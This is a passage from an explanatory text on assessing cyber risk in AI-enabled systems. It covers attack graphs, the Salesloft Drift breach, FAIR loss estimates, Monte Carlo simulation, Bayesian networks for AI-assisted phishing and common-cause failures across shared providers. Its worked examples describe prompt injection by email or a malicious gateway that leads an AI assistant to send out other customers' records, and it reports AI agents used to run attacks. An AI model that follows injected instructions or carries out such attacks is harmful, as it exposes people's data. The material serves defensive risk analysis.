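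A criminal could also get the records by email. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a hostile email gets past the firm's filter, a 0.4 chance that the model then follows its instructions, and a 0.6 chance that the assistant's reply then carries out other customers' records. This path also has a probability of 0.12. If the two paths are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.12) = 0.226

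Now replace the email path with one that starts at the gateway. The malicious version adds instructions to the model's input (0.4), and the assistant sends out other customers' records (0.6). Both paths now need the firm to install the same malicious package. If they are independent after that, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.6)²] = 0.211

The total is slightly lower because the paths tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that both succeed rises from 1.4% to 2.9%. The shared step is also a good place to intervene. Halving the chance that the firm installs a malicious gateway cuts the shared total from 0.211 to 0.106. With independent paths, the total falls only from 0.226 to 0.173, because the email path is unaffected.

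An attack tree can obscure this because the gateway step appears once under each branch. An assessor working through the branches separately might treat the two copies as different events and get 0.226. An attack graph avoids the problem by showing each condition, such as "the attacker holds the cloud keys", only once, however many paths pass through it. Its arrows show the steps that lead from one condition to another. To calculate probabilities for a whole graph, analysts often turn it into a Bayesian network, which accounts for shared causes.

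Security researchers have used attack trees and graphs since the late 1990s, mostly for ordinary computer networks, where an arrow usually represents a software flaw or a login. AI adds new kinds of arrow. In the email firm's graph, one arrow would run from "the attacker can send an email" to "the assistant queries the database". That step doesn't require a coding mistake or a stolen password, and its probability may change whenever the firm replaces the model.

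### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 an attacker took data from many companies through Drift, Salesloft's AI chat service for business websites. Customers could connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer details and support requests. To do so, they granted Drift an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another without a password.

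The attack started in Salesloft's code repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded material, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored the environments that ran the Salesloft and Drift applications. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that investigators found only limited exploration of the Salesloft application. The attacker got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

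Google's investigators found that from August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched that data for passwords and cloud keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attack used access that customers had granted to Drift and did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

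One of those customers was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare (2025) found that the attacker entered its Salesforce account on August 12, returned several times to study it, and copied the text of its support cases on August 17 in just over three minutes. The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious activity linked to them. The Record reported that Google estimated the campaign may have hit more than 700 companies using Drift.

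The last column below is a judgement about which organisation had the information to spot each link before the attack.

| Boundary | What the attacker gained | Whose assessment could have shown the link |
|---|---|---|
| Into Salesloft's code repositories | Code and a lasting foothold | Salesloft's |
| From the repositories to Drift's cloud | Access to the chat service's environment | Salesloft's |
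| From Drift's cloud to customers' tokens | Credentials for many companies' systems | Salesloft's; customers knew they had granted access, but probably not where Drift kept the tokens |
| From the tokens to customers' Salesforce accounts | Support cases and contact details | Each customer's, from Drift's permissions; Salesforce's, from the number of customers connected to Drift |
| From support cases to other accounts | Passwords and keys that might work elsewhere | Each customer's, by searching its own support cases |

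No organisation had the whole attack path within its own system boundary. Salesloft could have traced its code repositories to the tokens, but not to the secrets in a customer's support cases. Cloudflare could have found those secrets and seen that Drift could read them, but it could not see Salesloft's internal accounts. Drift might have looked like a minor supplier to a customer's assessor, because its visible function was answering website visitors.

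SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) analyses the attack as a path and identifies violations of the clean source principle, which requires anything that controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as that system. If Drift's token could read Cloudflare's support cases, then Drift's cloud and everything that could lead into it needed the same protection as those cases. SpecterOps sells software for mapping attack paths, so it has a commercial interest in this view of breaches, but the principle fits the facts well.

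On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce environment was untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts. An assessor who had mapped only the Salesforce connection would have missed this route.

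The breach is good evidence that attacks can cross several organisations and layers, but much weaker evidence of a problem specific to AI. Nothing in the investigators' accounts suggests that the attacker manipulated Drift's chat model, and a chat program without AI that held the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attacker. Still, AI services may make such attack paths more common, because an assistant that looks things up or acts for its users needs access to other systems.

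### A threat graph built with language models

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) tried to map connections across AI software in general. They collected 93 threats: 26 from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They also looked for known vulnerabilities in 854 machine learning code repositories, although their two subtotals add up to 856.

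Five AI agents collected much of the data. One refined a search that returned 4,820 articles, from which the researchers randomly sampled 300. OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted attack techniques, vulnerabilities and the stages of the model lifecycle each attack affected. Other agents searched the repositories' public discussions for CVE numbers, which produced 834 valid CVE records.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to check another model's sorting of the CVE records into eight kinds of threat. When that model was less than 60% confident in a label, GPT-4o reread the description and could change the label. On 200 records that people had labelled by hand, this raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.71 to 0.87. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also used those 200 records to choose the 60% threshold. If they did, the result may be somewhat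 inflated.

All this went into a graph whose points include CVE records, software packages, online discussions and attack techniques. Its links show, for example, that a flaw affects a package or that a discussion mentions a flaw. The software guesses some links from wording, connecting a flaw to an attack technique if their descriptions are similar enough. The paper reports 57,812 points, but its counts by type add up to only 45,278.

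A graph neural network, a model that learns from connected data, then estimates how severe each flaw is. It combines information about the flaw with an average of its neighbours' information. It does this twice, so each estimate can reflect points up to two links away. If the email firm's gateway had a newly reported flaw with a sparse description, the model could draw on similar attack techniques and other flaws in the same package.

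To train the model, the researchers needed a severity figure for each flaw. They calculated it from three CVSS version 2 scores:

Target = 0.5 × base score + 0.3 × exploitability + 0.2 × impact

A flaw with a base score of 7.5, exploitability of 8.6 and impact of 6.4 would have a target of 7.61. The base score already combines exploitability and impact, so the formula counts both twice.

Foundjem and colleagues checked the estimates in three ways, first by comparing them with the CVSS base scores of 651 vulnerabilities. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both methods put the vulnerabilities in the same order. They had trained the model to predict a figure made from CVSS scores, so CVSS is not the external ground truth they call it. The comparison shows that the model learned part of its target, but it can't show that the estimates are better than CVSS or that either measures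 real danger.

The second check is more useful because it compares the estimates with the cost of 87 cases in the AI Incident Database. The rank correlation was 0.58, which suggests that the model's estimates partly track actual harm. But there were few cases, and the database has the same reporting gaps that limit CORTEX. A related figure of 0.78 must also be wrong or wrongly described, because it is described as the number of matches among the ten highest-ranked cases divided by ten, which can only give a multiple of 0.1.

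For the third check, 16 analysts at a security operations centre used the severity estimates for two weeks, with software sorting alerts into high, medium and watch queues. Across 412 incidents, the average time to an analyst's first action fell from 37 minutes to 28, with no significant change in false alarms. However, the paper reports no comparison with queues based on ordinary CVSS scores, so the benefit may have come from sorting the alerts rather than from these particular estimates.

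The graph's links also differ from those in an attack graph. They mostly mean "affects", "mentions" or "resembles", whereas an arrow in an attack graph means that one success makes another possible. Foundjem and colleagues write that passing information between neighbours mimics the way threats spread in the real world, but two flaws can look alike even though no attacker could get from one to the other. The graph also has no point for the email firm's cloud keys or database, so it can't give the 12% chance calculated above.

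It is more helpful for finding dependencies that many AI projects share. Pillow, an image-processing package, accounted for vulnerabilities in 11 of the repositories studied. If the email firm used several tools that relied on Pillow, its assessor would have reason to check whether one flaw could affect them all.

The study's attack histories are closer to real paths. In one exercise, Microsoft's testers attacked its Azure machine learning service in eight phases. They used valid accounts to enter the internal network, found the model and its training data, and copied both. They used the copies to prepare hostile inputs, then successfully attacked the live service with them. A conventional weakness in account security helped them attack the model. An assessor could draw possible steps for an attack graph from such a history, then check which ones would work in the firm's own system.

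### CSIRO's five risk dimensions

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, take a more descriptive approach in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review from August 2026. This is a different paper from the prompt injection survey with the same short title. The review sorts risk in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water, into five "dimensions" according to how AI changes what happens.

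Its main example is an electricity company that uses an AI assistant to investigate faults and plan maintenance. An attacker alters one of the assistant's sources, such as a supplier's notice or a technical document. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe action, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. The table applies the five dimensions to this case.

| Dimension | Question for the assessor | In the electricity company |
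|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders now do with AI? | The attacker uses AI to tailor the false information |
| Infiltration pathways | How does the attack get in? | Through a document, model update or other outside source |
| Cross-system propagation | How does the harm spread? | Other tools reuse the false information, and neighbouring systems come under stress |
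| Control authority | Who really controls the outcome? | The operator has the final say but can't easily check the advice |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation contain the problem and recover? | The company and its supplier are unsure who should act |

A list of attack types would include the altered document under data poisoning or prompt injection, but it would contain little information about why a tired operator accepted the advice or why the company took so long to trace the fault. These reasons matter because the attack could fail if the operator had time to check the recommendation against a trusted manual.

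The review identifies several ways harm can spread. One compromised update to a model can harm every organisation that uses it. Automated systems can pass on a bad decision before anyone has time to intervene. Protective systems can make a disturbance worse if they react to one another. A simple attack graph represents the compromised update well, as a shared step. It is less suited to systems that keep reacting to one another, because the path then loops back on itself.

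*SoK* also recommends measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment, which the path calculation above leaves out. At Cloudflare, the attacker first got into the Salesforce account on August 12, and Salesloft cancelled Drift's tokens on August 20. The main theft on August 17 took about three minutes, so an alert at the start of that export would have helped only if software or a person could have stopped it almost immediately. A graph that gave only a 90% chance of detecting the theft would not show whether the response could be that fast.

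The evidence behind the propagation dimension is thin. The researchers kept 226 sources after screening and coded 157 of them as relevant to capability emergence, but only 23 as relevant to propagation. They acknowledge that failures spreading between sectors through AI are hard to observe and validate. Their source counts reflect what people have written about, not how often something happens. Because the framework assigns no probabilities, it can help the email firm's assessor explain how a bad reply might cause harm elsewhere, but not determine whether the gateway path or the email path is more likely.

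### Missing data, large graphs and hidden links

Attack graphs can produce precise figures from very uncertain inputs. Lowering each probability in the gateway path by 0.2 would give 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 2%, while raising each by 0.2 would give about 34%. An assessor who reported "12%" without that range would give a false impression of accuracy.

Foundjem and colleagues' larger dataset does not solve this problem, because their model estimates severity rather than the chance that an attacker completes a step. Their repository data also depends heavily on published CVE records, which would not normally cover the stolen tokens and customer-granted permissions that the Drift attacker used. The CSIRO framework avoids false precision by using words, but an assessor choosing between two repairs still needs some idea of which path matters more.

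The firm can replace some guesses with tests. An engineer could check whether the keys on the gateway's machine open the customer database. If they don't, the third step has a probability of zero and that path is ruled out. If they do, the assessor can raise the step's probability from 0.6 to nearly 1, which raises the probability of the whole path from 12% to about 20%. Nobody can test whether a criminal will take over the gateway's release process next year, so that figure remains a judgement.

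The number of paths is another difficulty. An attacker with ten choices at each step would have 1,000 possible paths over three steps and a million over six. Software can handle a large graph without listing every path, and Foundjem and colleagues report that the computation their method needs grows in proportion to the number of points and links. This makes the calculation manageable, but somebody still has to check that the links are right. The CSIRO framework is small, with only five dimensions, but the assessor must decide which of the firm's many connections to examine under each.

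Working backwards from what it most needs to protect is usually easier for a small firm. The email firm's assessor could start with the customer database and list the accounts that can read it, then the machines that hold keys to those accounts, then the suppliers that can change the software on those machines. This would find both gateway paths without mapping thousands of packages. It could still miss a path to something the firm had undervalued, such as old support emails containing passwords.

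Links inside suppliers are the hardest to find. CyberScoop reported that, even after the Drift investigation, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account, how they reached Drift's cloud environment and obtained the tokens, or why the tokens were there. A customer could hardly have mapped those steps in advance. Foundjem and colleagues acknowledge that their data may under-represent threats to closed-source models. *SoK* lists supplier secrecy and immature AI bills of materials among the obstacles to tracing dependencies, but its call for better dependency maps doesn't give customers the missing information.

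A customer can still treat everything inside the supplier as one step, such as "someone steals Drift's token". The customer would have to guess its probability roughly, perhaps using audits and past breaches. The next step is much easier to judge because the customer can look up what the token allows. Analysts using Beyer's TRACE method reason similarly when they consider what would happen if the source of each connection were already compromised. A Drift customer could have done this without knowing that Salesloft had a GitHub account.

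This shortcut works only if the customer knows about every connection. A company that remembered Drift's link to Salesforce but forgot Drift Email would have assessed the wrong path, as Elastic's experience shows. Before treating a supplier as a single step, the email firm's assessor would need a list of every credential the supplier holds and every system each one can access.

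## Estimating how often losses occur and how large they are

An attack path shows how the email firm could lose its customer records. To decide how much to spend on preventing that, the firm also has to estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost. Many organisations use a coloured grid for this, while others estimate the loss in money. Either way, the assessor needs some idea of how often attacks happen, and that frequency may be changing quickly as attackers take up AI.

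### Likelihood-impact matrices

A likelihood-impact matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each cell has a risk level, usually shown by a colour from green to red, so people also call the matrix a heat map. The assessor puts each risk in a cell, and the firm deals with the highest levels first. The email assistant's moderate risk rating came from NIST tables that work this way.

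Suppose the firm's matrix has three bands each for likelihood and impact. A likelihood below 10% a year is low, 10% to 50% is moderate, and anything above that is high. An impact below $100,000 is low, $100,000 to $1 million is moderate, and anything above that is high. Two moderate ratings give a moderate risk, while a low likelihood and a moderate impact give a low risk. The figures below are invented.

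| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost | Chance × cost | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant promises refunds that the firm doesn't owe | 12% | $150,000 | $18,000 | Moderate |
| A criminal steals the gateway's keys | 45% | $900,000 | $405,000 | Moderate |
| A supplier leaks old support emails | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Low |

The first two risks fall in the same cell, although the second is more than 22 times as large as the first. The third is four and a half times as large as the first but gets a lower level because it falls just below a boundary. Narrower bands would reduce both errors but not eliminate them. Levels also can't be added, so the firm can't use them to tell whether five moderate risks are worse than one high risk.

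These faults matter more when attack rates are changing. If AI raised the chance of a theft from 11% to 49% a year, the rating would stay moderate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, similarly criticize heat maps as too coarse to track small shifts in what AI can do. Huwyler (2025) writes in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that research has shown that matrices produce arbitrary and inconsistent results, but he relies on other people's work and does not test a matrix himself.

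The table slightly understates the usefulness of matrices, because the comparison only holds if the assessor can tell a 12% chance from a 45% one. If the assessor knows only that the chance is between 10% and 50%, the matrix loses no information, and a precise figure would be made up. A matrix is also quick to use, and a firm with hundreds of small risks may only need a rough sort. But a matrix is a poor basis for deciding whether a $50,000 repair is worth the cost.

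### Frequency and magnitude in FAIR

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which Jack Jones developed, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. In its simplest form, it takes two multiplications:

Losses per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Expected annual loss = losses per year × cost of each loss

In FAIR, "vulnerability" means the chance that an attempt succeeds, whereas NIST uses the word for the weakness itself. Suppose criminals attack the email assistant four times a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each loss costs $500,000. The firm can then expect 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years, at an average cost of $100,000 a year. If the number of attempts rises to 40 and nothing else changes, the firm can expect two losses a year, costing $1 million. To get back to $100,000, it would have to cut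 the success rate from 5% to 0.5%, or the cost of each loss to $50,000.

Other things would probably change. The extra attempts might come from less skilled people who had only just got the tools. If those 36 attempts each had a 1% chance of success, the expected loss would be $280,000. The second theft in a year might also cost less than the first, because the criminal would be taking the same records and the firm might have closed the route by then. But an AI agent that learns from each failure could have a better chance of success than the criminals the firm has faced before.

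FAIR splits each factor into parts that are easier to estimate. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come across the system and how likely they are to act when they do. AI could help attackers find more systems by scanning more of the internet, and could make them more likely to act by making an attack cheap enough to be worth trying on a small firm. The success rate depends on the attacker's capability and the strength of the defences.

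FAIR lists six kinds of loss: lost productivity, incident response, asset replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. The email firm's $500,000 might consist of $120,000 for investigating the theft and notifying customers, $50,000 for lost working time and replacement systems, $150,000 for fines and legal claims, and $180,000 for customers who leave. With this breakdown, the firm's lawyer can correct the estimate for fines and legal claims, and its sales manager can correct the one for lost customers. The total may still be wrong, but colleagues can see which assumption to dispute, which is harder with a yellow square on a risk matrix.

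### Monte Carlo simulation

The expected loss of $100,000 a year is an average. With four attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, the firm loses nothing in about 81% of years and several times the average in the others. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates this spread by simulating the same year thousands of times with different random draws. For the email firm, each run would have four steps.

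1. The software draws a number of attempts from the range the assessor has set.
2. For each attempt, it draws a random number to decide whether the attack succeeds.
3. For each success, it draws a cost.
4. It adds up the year's costs and records the total.

Suppose 60% of thefts cost $100,000, 30% cost $500,000 and 10% cost $2.9 million. The average is still $500,000. With enough runs, the simulation would produce results close to the following.

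| Result | 4 attempts a year | 40 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Years without any loss | 81% | 13% |
| Years with at least one $2.9 million loss | 2% | 18% |

With four attempts, a firm would need to set aside $500,000 to cover its losses in 95% of years. Neither that figure nor the average loss shows that about one year in 50 would bring a loss of $2.9 million or more, which might bankrupt a small company.

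This example can be worked out by hand, but simulation is more useful when the assessor is unsure of the inputs. If the firm thinks four attempts and 40 attempts are equally likely, the average loss becomes $550,000 and the chance of at least one $2.9 million theft is about 10%. Most of that chance comes from the possibility of 40 attempts, so finding out how often criminals attack the assistant would improve the estimate more than refining the cost of a theft.

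The software draws each risk separately unless the assessor links them. A simulation of the email firm's assistant, billing software and backups might therefore almost never produce a year in which all three fail, even if they run on the same cloud.

### Whether past attack rates still apply

Assessors usually estimate frequency from past events. Suppose the email firm recorded 20 attempts on its assistant in five years, then ten more in the next three months. The rate is 5.7 a year over the whole period, which gives an expected loss of about $143,000. Using only the last three months, the rate is 40 a year and the expected loss is $1 million. The full record gives a more stable estimate, but most of it may reflect methods that attackers no longer use. The last three months are more relevant, although a single persistent criminal could have made all ten attempts.

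On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks by criminals and others. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which let AI agents carry out much of an attack. Defenders originally built such software to test their own systems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC named six of these frameworks and found that they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. Many attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

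The agency also said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. The tools are "noisy" (easy to detect), although later ones may not be. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

In FAIR's terms, cheap tools that can run continuously should raise the number of attempts. Exhaustive searching should also raise the success rate at firms with a forgotten key or an unprotected service, while noisy behaviour should lower it at firms that monitor their systems. The statement gives no counts, so the email firm's assessor can't tell from it whether four attempts should become six or 40. A rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't necessarily mean more attacks overall, because some criminals may have switched from working by hand to using an agent.

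Three weeks before the November statement, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two reports are compatible because the agents in the November statement were exploiting old weaknesses. The rise also fits an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, in which the NCSC judged that AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

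Past data may remain a better guide to how much a loss will cost than to how often losses will occur. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If criminals still want customer records to sell, the email firm's old estimate of what a theft would cost is a reasonable start. That estimate could still be too low if an AI agent copies the whole database in the time a person would have needed to copy part of it.

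### What the Japanese breach counts measure

Japan's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives these monthly counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks through unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
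| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

*Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, reports the total of 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. An assessor who relied on that year's average of 3.4 reports a day would have been wrong by a factor of 15 in early October.

There was little warning in the broader statistics. *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026) reports that breaches of all kinds fell from 21,007 to 19,417 in the year to March 2026. There were 6,101 notifications in the next quarter, 25.7% above the average of the previous four quarters, according to MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026), but this increase was tiny compared with what followed in October.

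The cause of the October jump is much harder to determine. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but offers no supporting figures or cases. The regulator's table sorts reports by month and by the number of people affected, and has no column for the attacker's methods. A single widely exploited flaw, a gang newly targeting Japan, or greater willingness to report could each have contributed.

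The table also counts reports, not attacks. The Personal Information Protection Commission notes that if a company has outsourced its data processing, the company and its contractor may both report the same event. One break-in at a contractor with hundreds of clients could therefore produce hundreds of reports. Reports are counted in the month they arrived, so some October reports may concern earlier break-ins. The figures are preliminary, and 197 of the 830 October reports did not yet include the number of people affected. The figures also exclude reports that reach the regulator through other ministries, such as those from finance and telecommunications companies.

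The counts also leave out failed attacks, so they can't show whether attempts became more frequent or more successful. To separate AI's effect from the other possible causes, investigators would need to record which tools attackers used in a representative sample of breaches from before and after the jump.

The counts give the email firm good reason to stop treating last year's rate as reliable, but they don't justify multiplying it by 15. The assessor could run the simulation at several rates and tell the firm's managers the rate at which their decision would change. If restricting the assistant's account is worthwhile at four attempts a year, the firm doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 40.

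### A Bayesian network for AI-assisted phishing

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to estimate AI's contribution from its parts instead of waiting for a long record of attacks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity with several possible states. Arrows show which nodes influence which others, and each node has a table giving the probability of its states for every combination of states in the nodes that point to it.

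Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which a deceptive message gets someone to reveal a password or open a harmful link. Their illustrative network includes nodes for the AI's command of language and the quality of technical email filtering, and its final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They cite a test in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote to them, and 54% of recipients clicked. That was about the same rate as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12% for traditional phishing.

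A small network for the email firm's staff could use those two rates. Suppose half of the phishing messages they receive are personalised by AI, and the firm's filter lets through 20% of those but only 5% of the ordinary ones. The chance that a given message leads to a click is then:

(0.5 × 0.20 × 0.54) + (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.12) = 0.054 + 0.003 = 0.057

If the share of AI messages rises to 80%, the chance of a click rises from 5.7% to 8.8%. The firm can also use the network to reason from a click back to its likely source. If it knows only that somebody clicked, the probability that AI wrote the message is 0.054 ÷ 0.057, or about 95%. An assessor can change one input at a time to see which matters most. Here, a better filter for AI-written messages would help far more than a better filter for ordinary ones.

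Jackson and colleagues designed the method to help AI developers and governments tell when a model's contribution to cybercrime becomes intolerable, which is a different decision from the email firm's. The network would use test results for the model, specialists' attempts to misuse it, reports on real attackers, historical data and expert judgement. It would estimate the probability of each risk level (low, medium, high or intolerable) and revise these estimates as new evidence arrived.

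Developers' existing thresholds contain few numbers. One exception is the critical level set by the AI company Magic, which includes models that make it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find previously unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. An assessor could use a tenfold fall in cost as a scenario, but attacks would not necessarily increase tenfold, because attackers also need targets worth robbing and ways to turn stolen data into money.

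Nobody has yet validated the proposed network. Jackson and colleagues built toy models and say that no standard method exists for converting a model's test results into probabilities. They suggest seven kinds of validity test, including whether the network matches established descriptions of attacks and whether it would have predicted later incidents from the data available beforehand. Predicting later incidents would be the most convincing test. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies, whose reports are a likely source of inputs, may exaggerate threats to sell more products.

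Their case against the alternatives to a network is mixed. They reasonably object that a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that combine to cause an accident, is hard to revise as AI changes. Their objection that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs an established historical dataset is weaker, because an assessor can put expert estimates into a simulation just as easily as into a network. A network also needs many estimates, since a node with three influences, each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 27 combinations. The advantage of a network is that it makes the connections between risks explicit, and a simulation can then use them.

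Other published models have similar limits. Barrett and colleagues (2025) build Bayesian networks from ATT&CK techniques to estimate the risk from AI misuse. Jackson and colleagues note that such models often treat each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. FAIR-BN combines FAIR with a Bayesian network so that an estimate in money can reflect links between its inputs.

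A model of AI-assisted attacks can go out of date before anyone has collected enough data to check it. Lohn and Jackson's 2022 model of phishing is one of the few forecasts that can be compared with later evidence. They found that AI would match human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. In the test that produced the 54% rate, published two years later, AI did match the experts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because click rates depend heavily on who receives the messages.

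### Huwyler's taxonomy and loss model

Huwyler starts from the losses a company might suffer. He argues that engineers describe AI threats in technical terms while directors and lawyers want to know about liability, and that a shared list of threats could connect the two. His taxonomy has nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, unreliable outputs, drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. He divides these into 53 specific threats, although he gives the number as 52 in one passage.

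Each domain leads to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. For the email firm, the assessor would first turn the misuse domain into a concrete scenario, such as a stranger using prompt injection to obtain customer records. The assessor would then use expert judgment and past data to estimate how often this would happen and how much it would cost, lowering either estimate to account for any controls. A Monte Carlo simulation would combine the two estimates into a range of annual losses, from which the firm could set a reserve large enough for 95% of years. The $2.9 million theft showed that such a reserve can fail to cover the most serious loss.

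To validate the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between May and November 2025. All of them fitted one of its domains, with 81 classed as misuse, 36 as unreliable outputs and seven as supply chain incidents. This suggests that the domains are broad enough to cover publicly reported failures. The paper doesn't compare predicted losses with actual ones, so the exercise doesn't validate the loss model.

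Some of the categories overlap, which could also cause errors in the calculation. "Tainted open-source models" is a poisoning threat and "compromised pre-trained model" is a supply chain threat, but a backdoor in the email firm's base model would fit both. An assessor who estimated each separately would count the same loss twice. The incident shares also can't be used as frequencies. Supply chain attacks made up only 5% of the incidents, but one such attack can harm thousands of companies and still appear in a database as a single entry.

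A proper test would need many firms, because one firm would need decades to check its estimate of a loss that should occur in only 5% of years. If 200 firms each published the loss they expected to exceed in one year out of 20, about ten should exceed it in a typical year. If far more than ten did, that would suggest that the models were too optimistic or that one event had hit many of the firms together.

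### One provider, many victims

A common-cause failure is a group of failures with a single origin, such as a supplier that all the victims use. Suppose 100 firms each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that exactly k firms suffer one is:

C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms from 100. Adding the results for ten or more firms gives about 0.003%, or roughly one year in 29,000.

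Now suppose the firms share a cloud or model provider, and half of each firm's risk comes from a single event at that provider that would affect them all. That event has a 1% chance each year, and each firm also has about a 1% chance of a breach of its own.

| Result | Independent breaches | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's annual risk | 2% | 2% |
| Expected number of victims a year | 2 | 2 |
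| Years with no victims | 13% | 36% |
| Years with ten or more victims | 0.003% | 1% |

Sharing a provider makes a mass breach about 300 times as likely, although the expected number of victims is unchanged. It also means fewer breaches in ordinary years. An insurer with ten years of records would have a 90% chance of never having seen the shared event, and might conclude from the few breaches it had recorded that the firms were safer than average.

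A FAIR calculation for a single firm wouldn't show the difference, because the firm's own risk is 2% in both columns. The shared event could still cost the firm more than an isolated breach, since 100 firms would be looking for investigators and lawyers in the same week.

AI models add another shared weakness. If 100 firms build assistants on the same model, a malicious email that works against one may work against many of the others, even if nobody has broken into the model's provider. Each assistant's instructions and permissions would limit the damage to a different degree, so the outcome would lie somewhere between the two columns.

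Recent events in Japan resemble the right-hand column. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes an MM Research Institute survey of data breaches. Until the summer, the survey found fewer than ten a month at companies that provide cloud services to other businesses, such as email distribution and customer analysis. In November it found 52, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. One of them was a November 13 attack on Plaid's information service KARTE, which led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies.

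If all those companies filed reports, this attack alone would produce more reports than the Japanese regulator received from April 1 to October 16. It happened too late to explain the October jump, but similar attacks on providers might account for part of it. The figure of 52 cases also understates the providers' importance, because the survey counts the KARTE attack the same as a breach at a single shop. The institute links attacks on such collections of personal data to the development of AI, but the Jiji report gives no evidence that the KARTE attacker used AI.

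The Drift breach and the March attack on LiteLLM follow the same pattern. These cases are good evidence that common-cause failures happen and can be very large. They are less useful for estimating the 1% in the example, because nobody has counted the years in which similar providers had no breach.

### Whether large providers make their customers safer

A shared provider can also reduce each firm's own risk. A large cloud company can employ specialists that the email firm could not afford, and can repair a flaw once for all its customers. For example, Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own machines without waiting for anyone to install an update. This advantage grows if AI tools mainly help attackers find unrepaired systems, as the NCSC forecast. A firm that left a large provider to run its own servers might avoid the shared event but fall victim to a more ordinary attack.

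The 100-firm example can show both effects. Suppose moving to a large provider cuts each firm's own risk from 2% to 0.5% but adds a shared event with a 0.5% chance. Each firm's total risk falls to about 1%, and the expected number of victims falls from two to one, but the chance of ten or more victims in a year rises from 0.003% to about 0.5%.

Whether the firms as a group are better off depends on the cost of failing together. If a breach costs the same in either case, the move halves their expected losses. If each breach in the shared event costs m times as much as an isolated one, the group's expected annual loss, measured in isolated breaches, is:

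(100 × 0.005) + (0.005 × 100 × m) = 0.5 + 0.5m

This exceeds the original figure of two only if m is greater than three. A multiple that high seems unlikely for stolen customer records, since most of the costs fall on each firm separately. It seems more plausible for an outage that stops hospitals, payment services and their backup suppliers on the same day, because customers would have no alternative.

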